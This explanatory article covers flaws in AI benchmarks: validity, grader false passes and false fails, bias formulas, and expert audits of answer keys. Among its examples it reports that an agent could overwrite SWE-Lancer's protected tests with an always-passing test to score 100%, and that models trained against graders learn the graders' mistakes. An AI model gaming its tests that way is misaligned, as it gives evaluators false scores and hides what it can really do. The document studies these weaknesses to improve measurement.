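# Known flaws in AI benchmarks: finding them, judging which way they bias results, and measuring by how much

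## What a benchmark flaw is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method of marking that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The tasks might be multiple-choice questions, software bugs to repair or simulated airline customers to serve. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s. After decades of grand promises from AI researchers, the US defence research agency DARPA turned to narrow, concrete problems and scored each system on test data its builders had not seen. The paper compares a benchmark to an intelligence test. Both are measuring instruments whose scores are informative about the test-taker only if certain assumptions hold.

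A benchmark flaw is a property of the tasks, the marking or the test conditions that makes scores differ systematically from the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Such flaws are common. Answer keys contain mistakes, marking software rejects correct work, and some tasks can be passed without the skill they were written to test. Companies and governments use scores to decide what to release, fund or deploy, so it matters which way a flaw biases scores and by how much.

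### How a score comes about

Suppose a benchmark tests whether an AI system can handle airline bookings. Each task has an instruction, such as a customer's request for a seat on a morning flight, and a criterion for success. The system works in an environment, here a mock airline with a database of flights and reservations. The system is usually a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Another program, the harness, presents the task, runs the system, records every step and calls the grader.

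The grader compares the result with the ground truth, the answer or end state that the benchmark's authors treat as correct, and returns a pass or a fail. It may be a rule that compares two strings of text, a suite of software tests, or another language model acting as judge. The verdict can depend on what the grader checks. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

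The score is the average of the verdicts. In the notation of Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, if $A(x_i)$ is 1 when system $A$ passes task $x_i$ and 0 when it fails, the score over $N$ tasks is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i).$$

Reading $\bar{A}$ as a measure of ability means inferring what the system did from the verdict, and then inferring what it can do from what it did.

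### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity when a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when the grader returns a pass if and only if the system solved the task.

A swimming test lacks task validity if the water is shallow enough to stand in, because people who cannot swim can walk across. A pub quiz lacks outcome validity when the host's answer card gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, because the host will mark "Canberra" wrong and "Sydney" right.

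Both conditions are "if and only if" statements, so violating either one can make scores too high or too low. Scores are too high when a shortcut undermines task validity. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests sat in a password-protected archive whose contents an agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could swap in a test that always succeeds and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Task validity also fails when a capable system has no way to succeed, which makes scores too low. For example, websites built for the benchmark WebArena limited the rate of requests, which stopped agents from finishing. Outcome validity fails when a benchmark accepts wrong answers, which inflates scores. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real software bugs and unit tests judge the repair, but for 5.2% of the tasks, agents had passed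 the tests with an incorrect repair. Marking that is too rigid lowers scores instead. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research results, and Anthropic describes a grader for it that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

Such problems are common in popular benchmarks for agents. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues examined, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. They chose the ten for popularity and coverage of different skills, so the counts can't be used to estimate the rate among benchmarks in general.

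The two conditions can be hard to separate. Some airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes these tasks. Whether the task or the grader is at fault depends on what "solving" the task means. If it means leaving the booking alone, the empty reply did solve the task, and the flaw is that the task didn't require any ability. If it means recognising that the fare rules forbid the change, the grader was wrong to pass the empty reply. Zhu and colleagues give the case as an example of broken task validity and also list it as a violation of their checks on graders. The score is too high on either reading, but nobody can count the grader's mistakes until the benchmark's developers define what solving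 the task means.

### Flaws and chance

A benchmark is flawed if its tasks don't track the ability it is meant to measure or if its grader makes errors. A score can also differ from the true ability by chance, which isn't a flaw, when there are few tasks and runs.

Wang separates two sources of chance variation in benchmark results. Prediction noise arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the questions are only a sample of those the benchmark could equally well have used. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In Wang's illustration, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, each giving the same answers on every run. Counts like these have a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence of which model would do better on another 100 questions.

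*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Repeating a benchmark run reduces random error, sometimes a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for a simple test on single runs to tell them apart. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

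None of this fixes a flaw. A question with a wrong answer key still produces wrong verdicts, however many times the benchmark is run. Adding questions doesn't help either if the same people write them in the same way, because the new questions will have wrong keys about as often as the old ones. The average score becomes more stable, but it settles on the wrong value. When a language model acts as judge, its verdict on the same answer may vary from one run to the next. Averaging over many runs evens out that variation, but the judge's typical verdict may still be too harsh or too generous.

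Whether something counts as a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, calls this the measurement construct and recommends that evaluators define it precisely in advance, including what it leaves out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows why this definition matters. Suppose a cap on the amount of text an agent may process stops it halfway through a simulated cyberattack. The cap makes the score too low if the benchmark is meant to measure the agent's general capacity for such attacks. If it is meant to measure what the agent can do within that cap, the score is correct, and the only doubt is whether it applies to other settings.

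Kirgis and colleagues define internal validity as the fit between score and capability, and external validity as the fit between capability and real-world use. Benchmark flaws are problems of internal validity. They also cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. That should concern anyone buying a coding agent, but it is a flaw in the benchmark only if its creators present a pass as proof that the code could be merged.

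### False passes and false fails

Graders make two kinds of errors. A false pass is an attempt that the grader marks as passed although the system did not solve the task. A false fail is an attempt that the grader marks as failed although the system solved it.

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly fails 6 of those 60 and wrongly passes 4 of the other 40.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
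|---|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the task | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Agent did not solve it | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The true success rate is 60% and the reported score is 58%, so the net error is 2 points, while the gross error is 10 wrong verdicts out of 100. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the score is about 5 points, so nobody would notice the bias from the score alone. With 10,000 tasks and the same error rates, the standard error falls to half a point, and the confidence interval around 58% would exclude the true rate.

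Net and gross error are equal when all the mistakes are in the same direction. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran a data-analysis agent on 153 questions with numerical answers, and a person who read every transcript found 72 of the answers correct. A strict grader that took the last number in the output as the agent's answer passed only 19. It made 53 false fails and no false passes, so the agent scored 12% instead of 47%. Searching for the answer near the question's own keywords cut the false fails to 10, and handing failed cases to a language model that read the whole output cut them to 2. Only one person labelled the answers, and that person could see the automatic grades during a first screening, but this probably matters little because each transcript had only one number to check.

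More often the errors partly cancel. BIRD is a benchmark in which systems translate plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and re-ran 16 agents on all 100. For the average agent, 16.4 verdicts changed from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail, so the score rose by only 8.4 points even though 24.4 verdicts changed.

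Not all of those changes reflect grader errors, because Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 of the questions, so the agents were then answering different questions. But on 12 examples where only the reference query changed, the agent CHESS went from fail to pass. In 11 of them, its original query already matched the corrected answer, so those were false fails. Another agent lost two passes that had been false, because it and the human annotator had both left out the keyword that stops a query from counting an item twice.

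### Score, gap and order

The two BIRD agents show that how far false fails and false passes cancel depends on the system, so a small net error can still put systems in the wrong order. The earlier example had an agent that solved 60 tasks but scored 58. If a second agent solves 57 but its answers happen to suit the grader, with 2 false fails and 5 false passes, it scores 60. The first agent's true lead of 3 points is then reported as a deficit of 2.

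A flaw can therefore distort the absolute score, the gap between two systems, or their order, and a flaw that distorts scores may leave the order intact. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from working scientists, used three language models to judge 1,602 runs by nine models. The judges put the runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement coefficient of 0.955 out of 1, but their average marks differed by a full point. Two of the nine models reach the rubric's level 8 on two judges' marks, but none do on the third judge's. The choice of judge thus has little effect on which model looks better, but it can change whether any model looks good enough.

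A stable result can still be wrong. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that judges who all see the same distorted input, such as conversations with unrealistic simulated customers, will agree with one another and all be wrong.

Corrections to answer keys give more direct but mixed evidence. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-scored 103 image classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones. The best model rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the rankings changed less than the accuracies. On BIRD, corrections changed the rankings much more. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader dropped to seventh. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was only 0.32. That figure is imprecise because it comes from 16 agents and 100 questions, but sampling alone does not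 explain the change. Before correction, the agents ranked much the same on those 100 questions as on the full set of 1,534, with a correlation of 0.85. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture, and some of the best models on its main metric fell to the bottom.

Whether benchmark errors bias a comparison between systems seems to depend on whether they affect all systems alike or favour particular habits. An agent that shares the annotators' bad habits gains from a faulty answer key. Anthropic reports a case from the evaluation group METR in which agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the target.

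Benchmark authors cannot remove every such problem. Zhu and colleagues accept this, particularly where tests or language models do the grading, and ask authors to report the effect of whatever remains. For each flaw, an author then has to explain what it is, why it remains, whether it raises or lowers scores, by how much, and how one knows. The impossible tasks in τ-bench are an example. On 38% of the airline tasks, the grader treats an unchanged database as success. The flaw remains as long as the grader checks only the database, because a correct refusal and a complete failure to act leave it in the same state. The flaw raises scores by at most 38 percentage points, and by less for a working agent that recognises some of the forbidden requests. One can find out how much less only by reading that agent's transcripts. Zhu and colleagues tested for the flaw with an agent that returns nothing,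 which scored 38%, compared with 35% for a real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

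## Why flaws remain and what decides the direction of their bias

Careful authors can remove many flaws from a benchmark, but not all, and new ones appear after release. Whether the remaining flaws make a score too high or too low depends partly on how good the tested system is.

### Why some flaws always remain

Coding benchmarks judge a program by running tests on it. Software engineers use the word "oracle" for the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400, so 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. Suppose a benchmark tests the function on 2023, 2024 and 2000. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900.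 Adding 1900 catches that program, but not one that looks up the four tested years in a stored list and guesses the rest. Every finite set of tests lets some wrong programs through, because it checks the output only for the inputs it contains.

Extra tests help only if their inputs can expose a mistake. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the function ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Random negative inputs cannot distinguish ReLU from a program that always returns zero. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, tested programs on too narrow a set of random inputs, which overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points.

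Zhu and colleagues advise authors to measure the quality of their tests, for instance by code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Coverage gives only weak assurance. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a program whose tests ran 83% of its statements without checking any of the results. It also cites an experiment with 31,000 test suites, in which coverage correlated only low to moderately with effectiveness among suites of equal size.

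Stricter tests can cause the opposite error and fail a correct program, for example by requiring a function name or an error message that the task never mentioned. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) notes that an oracle can hardly avoid both false passes and false fails.

Tests can share a mistake with the program they check. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system and a compiler that AI wrote. The compiler got one form of multiplication wrong, but a test that stored values in an array and read them back kept passing because both steps used the same wrong position.

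Questions answered in words raise a similar problem, since benchmark authors cannot list every correct answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks and found problems with up to 30% of the items in the reading-comprehension sets, largely because the questions were too open-ended.

Looser matching rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. A grader that searches for the right answer anywhere in a response also passes a response that lists every possible answer, or one that puts "not" in front of the right one. Chen (2026) found in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that τ-bench accepts a required number inside a longer one, so "540" would satisfy a check for "54". Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's string matching overstates performance by 5.2%. They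 also cite a case in which unstated assumptions about answer format understated performance by 5.3%.

Experts could catch many of these errors, but their time is expensive. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. At 15 minutes a question, reading them all once would take 3,500 hours and cost $350,000 at $100 an hour.

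A single reading would not settle every case either, because experts disagree. Specialists checking GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, answered each other's questions and matched the writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the specialist had made an identifiable mistake. That left 26% of the questions where either the question or the specialist could be at fault. A benchmark's estimated error rate can also depend on who checks it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that two groups relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and that for 86% of the images they agreed on whether the original label was right. The share of original labels that were wrong was 11.1% according to one group's labels and 15.7% according to the other's.

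Some items have no single correct answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists items with duplicate options and items whose answers depend on a convention. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that engineers may disagree about what software behaviour is correct. Errors also spread by copying. The item-response audit found that later benchmarks built from GSM8K, a mathematics test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had inherited mistakes from them, sometimes across many generated variants.

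To save expert time, Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the items that at least one of several language models got wrong. They acknowledge that this misses a bad item if every model's answer matches the key. The method is good at finding errors that make models fail but often misses those that let them pass, so a benchmark cleaned this way will tend to keep its false passes.

Other flaws arise after release. A benchmark that uses live websites or current software packages changes whenever they do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that scores on web tasks depend on how often agents meet a CAPTCHA. New information also appears online, so an agent may find an answer that was not there when the benchmark was released. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment at release. That keeps the test stable, but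 a frozen copy of the web lacks the interruptions and changes that agents meet in real use.

Publishing a benchmark also encourages developers to optimise for it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train on, and they note that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Such training rewards whatever the grader passes, so a model can learn the grader's mistakes along with the skill. For example, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical tests but does harm when the model is used as a clinical assistant.

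Fixing a flaw in a benchmark makes its old scores incomparable with new ones unless someone reruns the old models. There may be years of such scores, because many flaws come to light only when a stronger model finds a shortcut.

### Old errors matter more as models improve

As a model improves, a benchmark's broken items account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose 5% of the items are broken and reject every right answer. If a model solves 50% of the sound items, the sound items it fails make up 47.5% of the benchmark and the broken ones add another 5%, so broken items account for about 10% of its failures. If a model solves 95% of the sound items, the ones it fails make up only 4.75% of the benchmark, and broken items account for 51% of its failures. For a model that solves 99%, the share is 84%.

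These numbers are realistic. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper that Truong summarises, reports that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, and leading models were already scoring around 95% on the benchmark by early 2025. In most of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues checked, bad items caused more than half of the models' failures.

The other failures can be real model errors. After removing bad items, Vendrow and colleagues still found simple questions that leading models of the time got wrong. One described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee. Developers tend to abandon a benchmark once scores reach 90–95% because they assume only label errors remain, so they may never look for such failures.

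*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured how label errors accumulate among the ImageNet images that models get wrong. Of the images that a single standard classifier gets wrong, 28% are mislabelled. The share rises to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group get wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a hard test should contain.

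A new benchmark built from the items current models fail can collect many items with wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and 32% of the ImageNet pictures in it have no correct label. ImageNet-A also started from model failures, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. Its estimated error rate is 10%, about the same as ImageNet's.

A question that every model fails is worth rechecking, particularly if the models all give the same answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that twelve models all got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. On another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. No clinician reviewed the 107, so some may be sound questions on which the models make the same mistake.

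### When a grader's errors raise or lower the score

The effect of false passes and false fails on a score follows from counting them. Let $p$ be the true success rate and $q$ the reported score. Let $m$ be the share of solved attempts that the grader wrongly fails, and $a$ the share of unsolved attempts that it wrongly passes. The grader passes a share $1-m$ of the solved attempts and a share $a$ of the rest, so

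$$q = (1-m)p + a(1-p).$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the bias:

$$q - p = a(1-p) - mp.$$

False passes add $a(1-p)$ to the score and false fails subtract $mp$. A weak system fails most tasks, which gives the grader many chances to make a false pass. A strong system solves most tasks, which gives it many chances to make a false fail. The two effects cancel when

$$p = \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

Below that point the score is too high, and above it the score is too low.

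A grader that passes 5% of wrong solutions ($a = 0.05$) and fails 10% of correct ones ($m = 0.10$) overstates the score when the true solve rate $p$ is below 1/3 and understates it when $p$ is above 1/3. A system that truly solves 20% of tasks gains 4 points from false passes and loses 2 from false fails, so it scores 22%, which is 2 points too high. One that solves 90% gains half a point and loses 9, so it scores 81.5%, which is 8.5 points too low. A system that solves nothing still scores 5%, and a perfect system scores only 90%.

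Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same result for language models acting as judges. In their example, a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) extends the formula to win rates, where a judge picks the better of two responses. If the judge errs 10% of the time in each direction, a system that people prefer in 70% of comparisons gets a win rate of 66%, and its rival gets 34% instead of 30%.

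The formula also shows why wrong answer keys usually lower scores. Suppose a four-option question has the wrong key. Every system that knows the answer is marked wrong, so $m = 1$. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect options, a third of them match the key, so $a = 1/3$. The bias changes sign at $p = 1/4$, the success rate of blind guessing, so the wrong key lowers the score of any system that does better than chance.

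Either rate can change as systems improve. A strong coding agent's failed solutions may pass weak tests more often than a weak agent's because they are near misses, and training against the grader can make false passes more common still. Both changes raise $a$, which raises the success rate at which the bias turns negative. An evaluator should therefore measure $a$ and $m$ on a hand-checked sample from recent systems before solving the formula for $p$.

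### Shared and system-specific error rates

If two systems $A$ and $B$ face the same error rates, subtracting their scores gives

$$q_A - q_B = (1-a-m)(p_A - p_B).$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $m = 0.10$, every gap shrinks to 85% of its true size, so a lead of 10 points appears as 8.5. The ranking stays the same as long as $a + m$ is below 1. The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, but adding tasks can compensate for that.

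The order of the systems is reliable only if they share the same error rates, and Chen measured a case in which they did not. Four agents produced 4,320 recorded runs on τ-bench's retail tasks. τ-bench's grader determines the correct end state by running the reference solution in the same database the agent used, and it does not undo the changes afterwards. The benchmark's own runner avoids this fault because it captures the agent's result first. Chen's harness graded each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution's changes. Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database cut the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

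The correction lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 98.0% to 64.4% and Qwen3.7-Plus's from 97.7% to 73.1%. No run changed from fail to pass, so $m$ is zero by the corrected verdicts and the formula gives $a$ for each agent. The value of $a$ is about 94% for the DeepSeek model, 91% for Qwen3.7-Plus and only 70% for the weakest agent, Qwen3.8-Flash. If $a$ had been the average 83% for all four agents, Qwen3.7-Plus would have led the DeepSeek model by about 1.4 points before the correction. DeepSeek's original lead of 0.3 points was too small to mean anything, so the main harm was hiding a real gap of almost 9 points. The corrected scores are also imperfect because they still depend on τ-bench's loose matching of numbers.

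*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) works out exactly when label errors reverse the ranking of two yes-or-no classifiers, if each label is correct with probability $r$. A wrong label turns a right answer into a fail and a wrong answer into a pass, so $a = m = 1-r$ and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $2r-1$. Labels that are 80% accurate reduce a 5-point lead to 3 points.

Only items on which the classifiers disagree affect the gap between their scores. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 10% of items and the worse one alone on 8%, a true lead of 2 points. If the labels are 75% accurate on the first group and 90% accurate on the second, the expected gap is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 8 = -1.4$ points, so the worse classifier scores higher on average. Dorner and Hardt mention that this can happen if the worse classifier trained on part of the test set and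 learned its wrong labels.

### Common flaws and their usual direction

Researchers can measure shortcuts in multiple-choice questions by showing a model only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) did this for twelve benchmarks. Models averaged 84.5% on items that could be answered from the options alone and 69.0% on the others. Some of the difference may be because the items with shortcuts are also easier, but it appeared in eleven of the twelve benchmarks. In the exception, a set of algebra problems called AQUA, models scored slightly lower on the items with shortcuts.

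The table shows which way this flaw and others usually bias results. The conditions in the last column follow from how each flaw works, and measured cases exist for only some of them.

| Flaw | Usual effect on scores | What would cancel or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Too low, because right answers fail | The system makes the same mistake as the key's author, or does worse than guessing |
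| Tests that miss faulty programs | Too high, by 31 points on KernelBench | The tests also demand details that the task left open, so correct programs fail |
| Exact text matching | Too low, because correct answers in another form fail | The author loosens the match until it accepts lists of guesses |
| Options that give away the answer | Too high, as the *BenchMarker* results suggest | The clue points to a wrong option |
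| Task that nobody can complete | Too low | The grader counts doing nothing as success, as on τ-bench's airline tasks |
| Rate limits, CAPTCHAs and changed websites | Too low | The changed site, or another page, now shows the answer |
| Solution left where the agent or grader can read it | Too high, by 29 points in Chen's runs | The leftover data conflicts with the next task and breaks it |
| Test questions in the training data | Too high | The model memorised a wrong answer that the authors have since corrected |
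| Items chosen because models fail them | Too low, because wrong labels accumulate | People remove unclear and mislabelled items afterwards |
| Language model as judge | Too high for weak systems, too low for strong ones | One of the judge's two error rates is close to zero, so the bias keeps one sign |

### Which error costs more

A bias that is harmless in one use of a benchmark can be dangerous in another. *TinyMonOS* calls a false pass the most dangerous output of a test, because the AI agent writing the software trusts it and builds on faulty code. A company choosing a customer-service agent has a similar reason to worry about scores that are too high.

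In a test for hazardous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, an underestimate is the dangerous error. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of attack tasks, and the grader has $a = 0.02$ and $m = 0.15$. A model that truly solves 55% scores 47.7%, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. An overestimate could lead to needless restrictions, but people can find that mistake by checking the successful runs. False fails are mixed in with the real failures, which might go unchecked.

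Kapoor and colleagues argue that early warning requires an upper bound on what an agent can do under favourable conditions, which an average benchmark score doesn't provide. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. It succeeded after people stepped in five times. Four interventions dealt with Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a crash in the surrounding software, and only one dealt with a lapse by the agent. An automated benchmark could easily have recorded a failure. One success with this kind of help shows the task is feasible, but not how often the agent would manage it.

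Authors can choose a grader to suit the benchmark's intended use. When the benchmark tests for a hazardous ability, a lenient grader followed by human review of every pass keeps false fails low, and the review is practical while passes are rare. If an agent will act on the verdict without a human check, a strict grader is safer.

### The case for tolerating errors

Because some errors always remain, benchmark authors might do better to spend their money on more items than on cleaner ones. Dorner and Hardt prove a result of this kind for an author who can pay for a fixed number of labels and wants to know which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. If the budget is large enough, collecting one label on each of many more items is more likely to identify the better classifier than the usual practice of collecting several labels per item and taking the majority.

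A rough calculation shows why. If each label is 80% accurate, the majority of three is 89.6% accurate, which raises the expected gap between the classifiers from 60% to 79% of its true size, a factor of 1.32. Spending the same money on three times as many items, with one label each, reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is a larger gain. The proof covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception at smaller ones.

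Another defence of flawed benchmarks is that errors only limit the useful range of scores. If experts agree on the answers to 74% of a benchmark's questions, as they did for the full GPQA set, then 74% can serve as a ceiling. Below it, rising scores still reflect growing knowledge, provided that models learn to answer the sound questions before the faulty ones. Above it, a model may still improve by predicting question writers' mistakes, which is a different skill from knowing the subject.

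Both arguments are persuasive when the systems being ranked are far from perfect, but both depend on the errors being spread fairly evenly. Dorner and Hardt assume that each label is more likely right than wrong and that errors do not favour the worse classifier. The first assumption fails when most annotators share a misconception, and having them label more items will repeat the error. The second can fail in practice too, as the agents that matched BIRD's annotation mistakes show. Dorner and Hardt therefore still advise collecting several labels for each item in a small sample first, to check whether the errors are random.

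Their result also holds only when items are easy to produce. Pictures take little effort to collect, but a realistic task for an agent needs a working environment, a reference solution and tests. An author who has built all that gains more from checking the task than from building another with the same faults. The theorem covers only yes-or-no labels, and extending it to questions with more possible answers remains an open problem.

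Dorner and Hardt also exclude cases where the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking. These include safety thresholds, because a developer cannot tell from a ranking whether a model has crossed one, and claims of reliability. On a benchmark with 5% broken items, a model that never makes a mistake scores 95% and one that fails 1% of the sound items scores about 94%, but these scores do not show which model is safe to leave unsupervised.

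## Expert re-checking of questions and answer keys

The most direct way to find out how many of a benchmark's items are broken is to have subject experts work through them again. Expert time is expensive, so auditors also use AI models and statistics to decide which items to check first. How they select items affects how to interpret the resulting error rate.

### The steps of an audit

Auditors first draw items at random, so that the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in the whole benchmark. Experts then solve each item without seeing the answer key, because someone who has seen the key may look for reasons it is right and miss a second defensible answer. When an expert's answer differs from the key, a second expert or a group discussion settles which is correct, since the expert is sometimes wrong, as the GPQA figures showed.

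Next, the auditors sort the flaws by type, since a wrong key and a missing diagram affect scores differently. They report the error rate with a confidence interval. If 48 of 100 randomly drawn items are flawed, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 58%, and narrowing it to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take nearly 400 items. Finally, they correct the items and grade the systems again. They can apply a corrected key to the old answers, but the systems have to answer any reworded question again.

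### BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow

Jin and Zhu followed most of these steps in their audit of two database-query benchmarks, but their experts saw the answer keys. The audit covered all 498 distinct examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset chosen by BIRD's team, and the 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries.

For each example, an AI agent first ran small queries on the real database, each testing one aspect of the reference query, and then wrote a report. Two of the four researchers independently checked every example the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. The researchers then looked for the same mistakes in other examples from the same databases and, for BIRD, added errors from an earlier review by a team called Arcwise.

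Expert re-checking found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 62.8% of the Spider examples. Some examples contain several errors, so the rows in the table add up to more than the totals.

| Error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | Latitude and longitude are swapped | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the database | "His post" leads to the people who edited a post instead of its owner | 152 | 44 |
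| The annotator lacked subject knowledge | Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap behind count as not finishing | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Any of these | | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

Arcwise had found errors in only 161 (32.3%) of the same 498 BIRD examples, so sampling chance can't explain the difference. The agent rediscovered 138 of the 161 errors Arcwise found and led the researchers to 90 new ones, and the search for repeated mistakes added 12 more. The most common errors were misreadings of the database, which are hard to notice without running queries. The higher rate therefore probably reflects a more thorough search.

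The true rate could be higher, because nobody fully reviewed the 224 BIRD examples that the agent passed. It could also be lower, because the agent's report may have swayed the reviewers in doubtful cases. Jin and Zhu also count any ambiguity as an error, so a narrower definition could lower the rate. They made 48 corrections in a random sample of 100 examples from the full BIRD development set, which suggests that the Mini-Dev subset is not unusually bad. But that check relied on the same agent, so it can't reveal errors the agent tends to miss.

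Correcting that sample raised the scores of 12 of the 16 agents tested and lowered the other four. Agents moved an average of five places in the ranking. The agent GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth, although its score rose slightly, because others gained more. The new ranking also depended on how much the auditors corrected. Fixing only the reference queries, and not the faulty questions, produced a ranking that had a correlation of just 0.59 with the one after full correction.

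### Random and targeted choice of items

When most items are sound, experts have to check many randomly chosen items to find a few errors. They find more errors in the same time by checking the items that models fail, but the error rate among those items is higher than in the benchmark as a whole, as it was with the ImageNet labels.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* measures how often the official answer is disputed in VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, with ten human answers per question. It counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten people gave it. Of all questions, 13% have a disputed answer, compared with 53% of those that every model fails. For one question that every model fails, the official answer is "photoshop", which only one of the ten people gave, while the models answered "camouflage", "genetics" and "zebra". Applying the 53% rate to the whole benchmark would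 overstate the problem about fourfold.

*From Small to Large* used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys for three groups of medical questions. Without being told which group a question came from, the model chose its own answer and then rated the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key the model had faulted. The model's objections survived this review for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of a random sample of 60 that all twelve had answered correctly.

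Finding no errors in only 60 questions still allows an error rate of up to about 5%. The AI auditor may also have made the same mistake as the twelve models, in which case it would have approved a wrong answer in the key. Human experts would have been a better check on this group in particular.

### What agreement among models reveals about MMLU

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to search for wrong answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer, which differed from the key.

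The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

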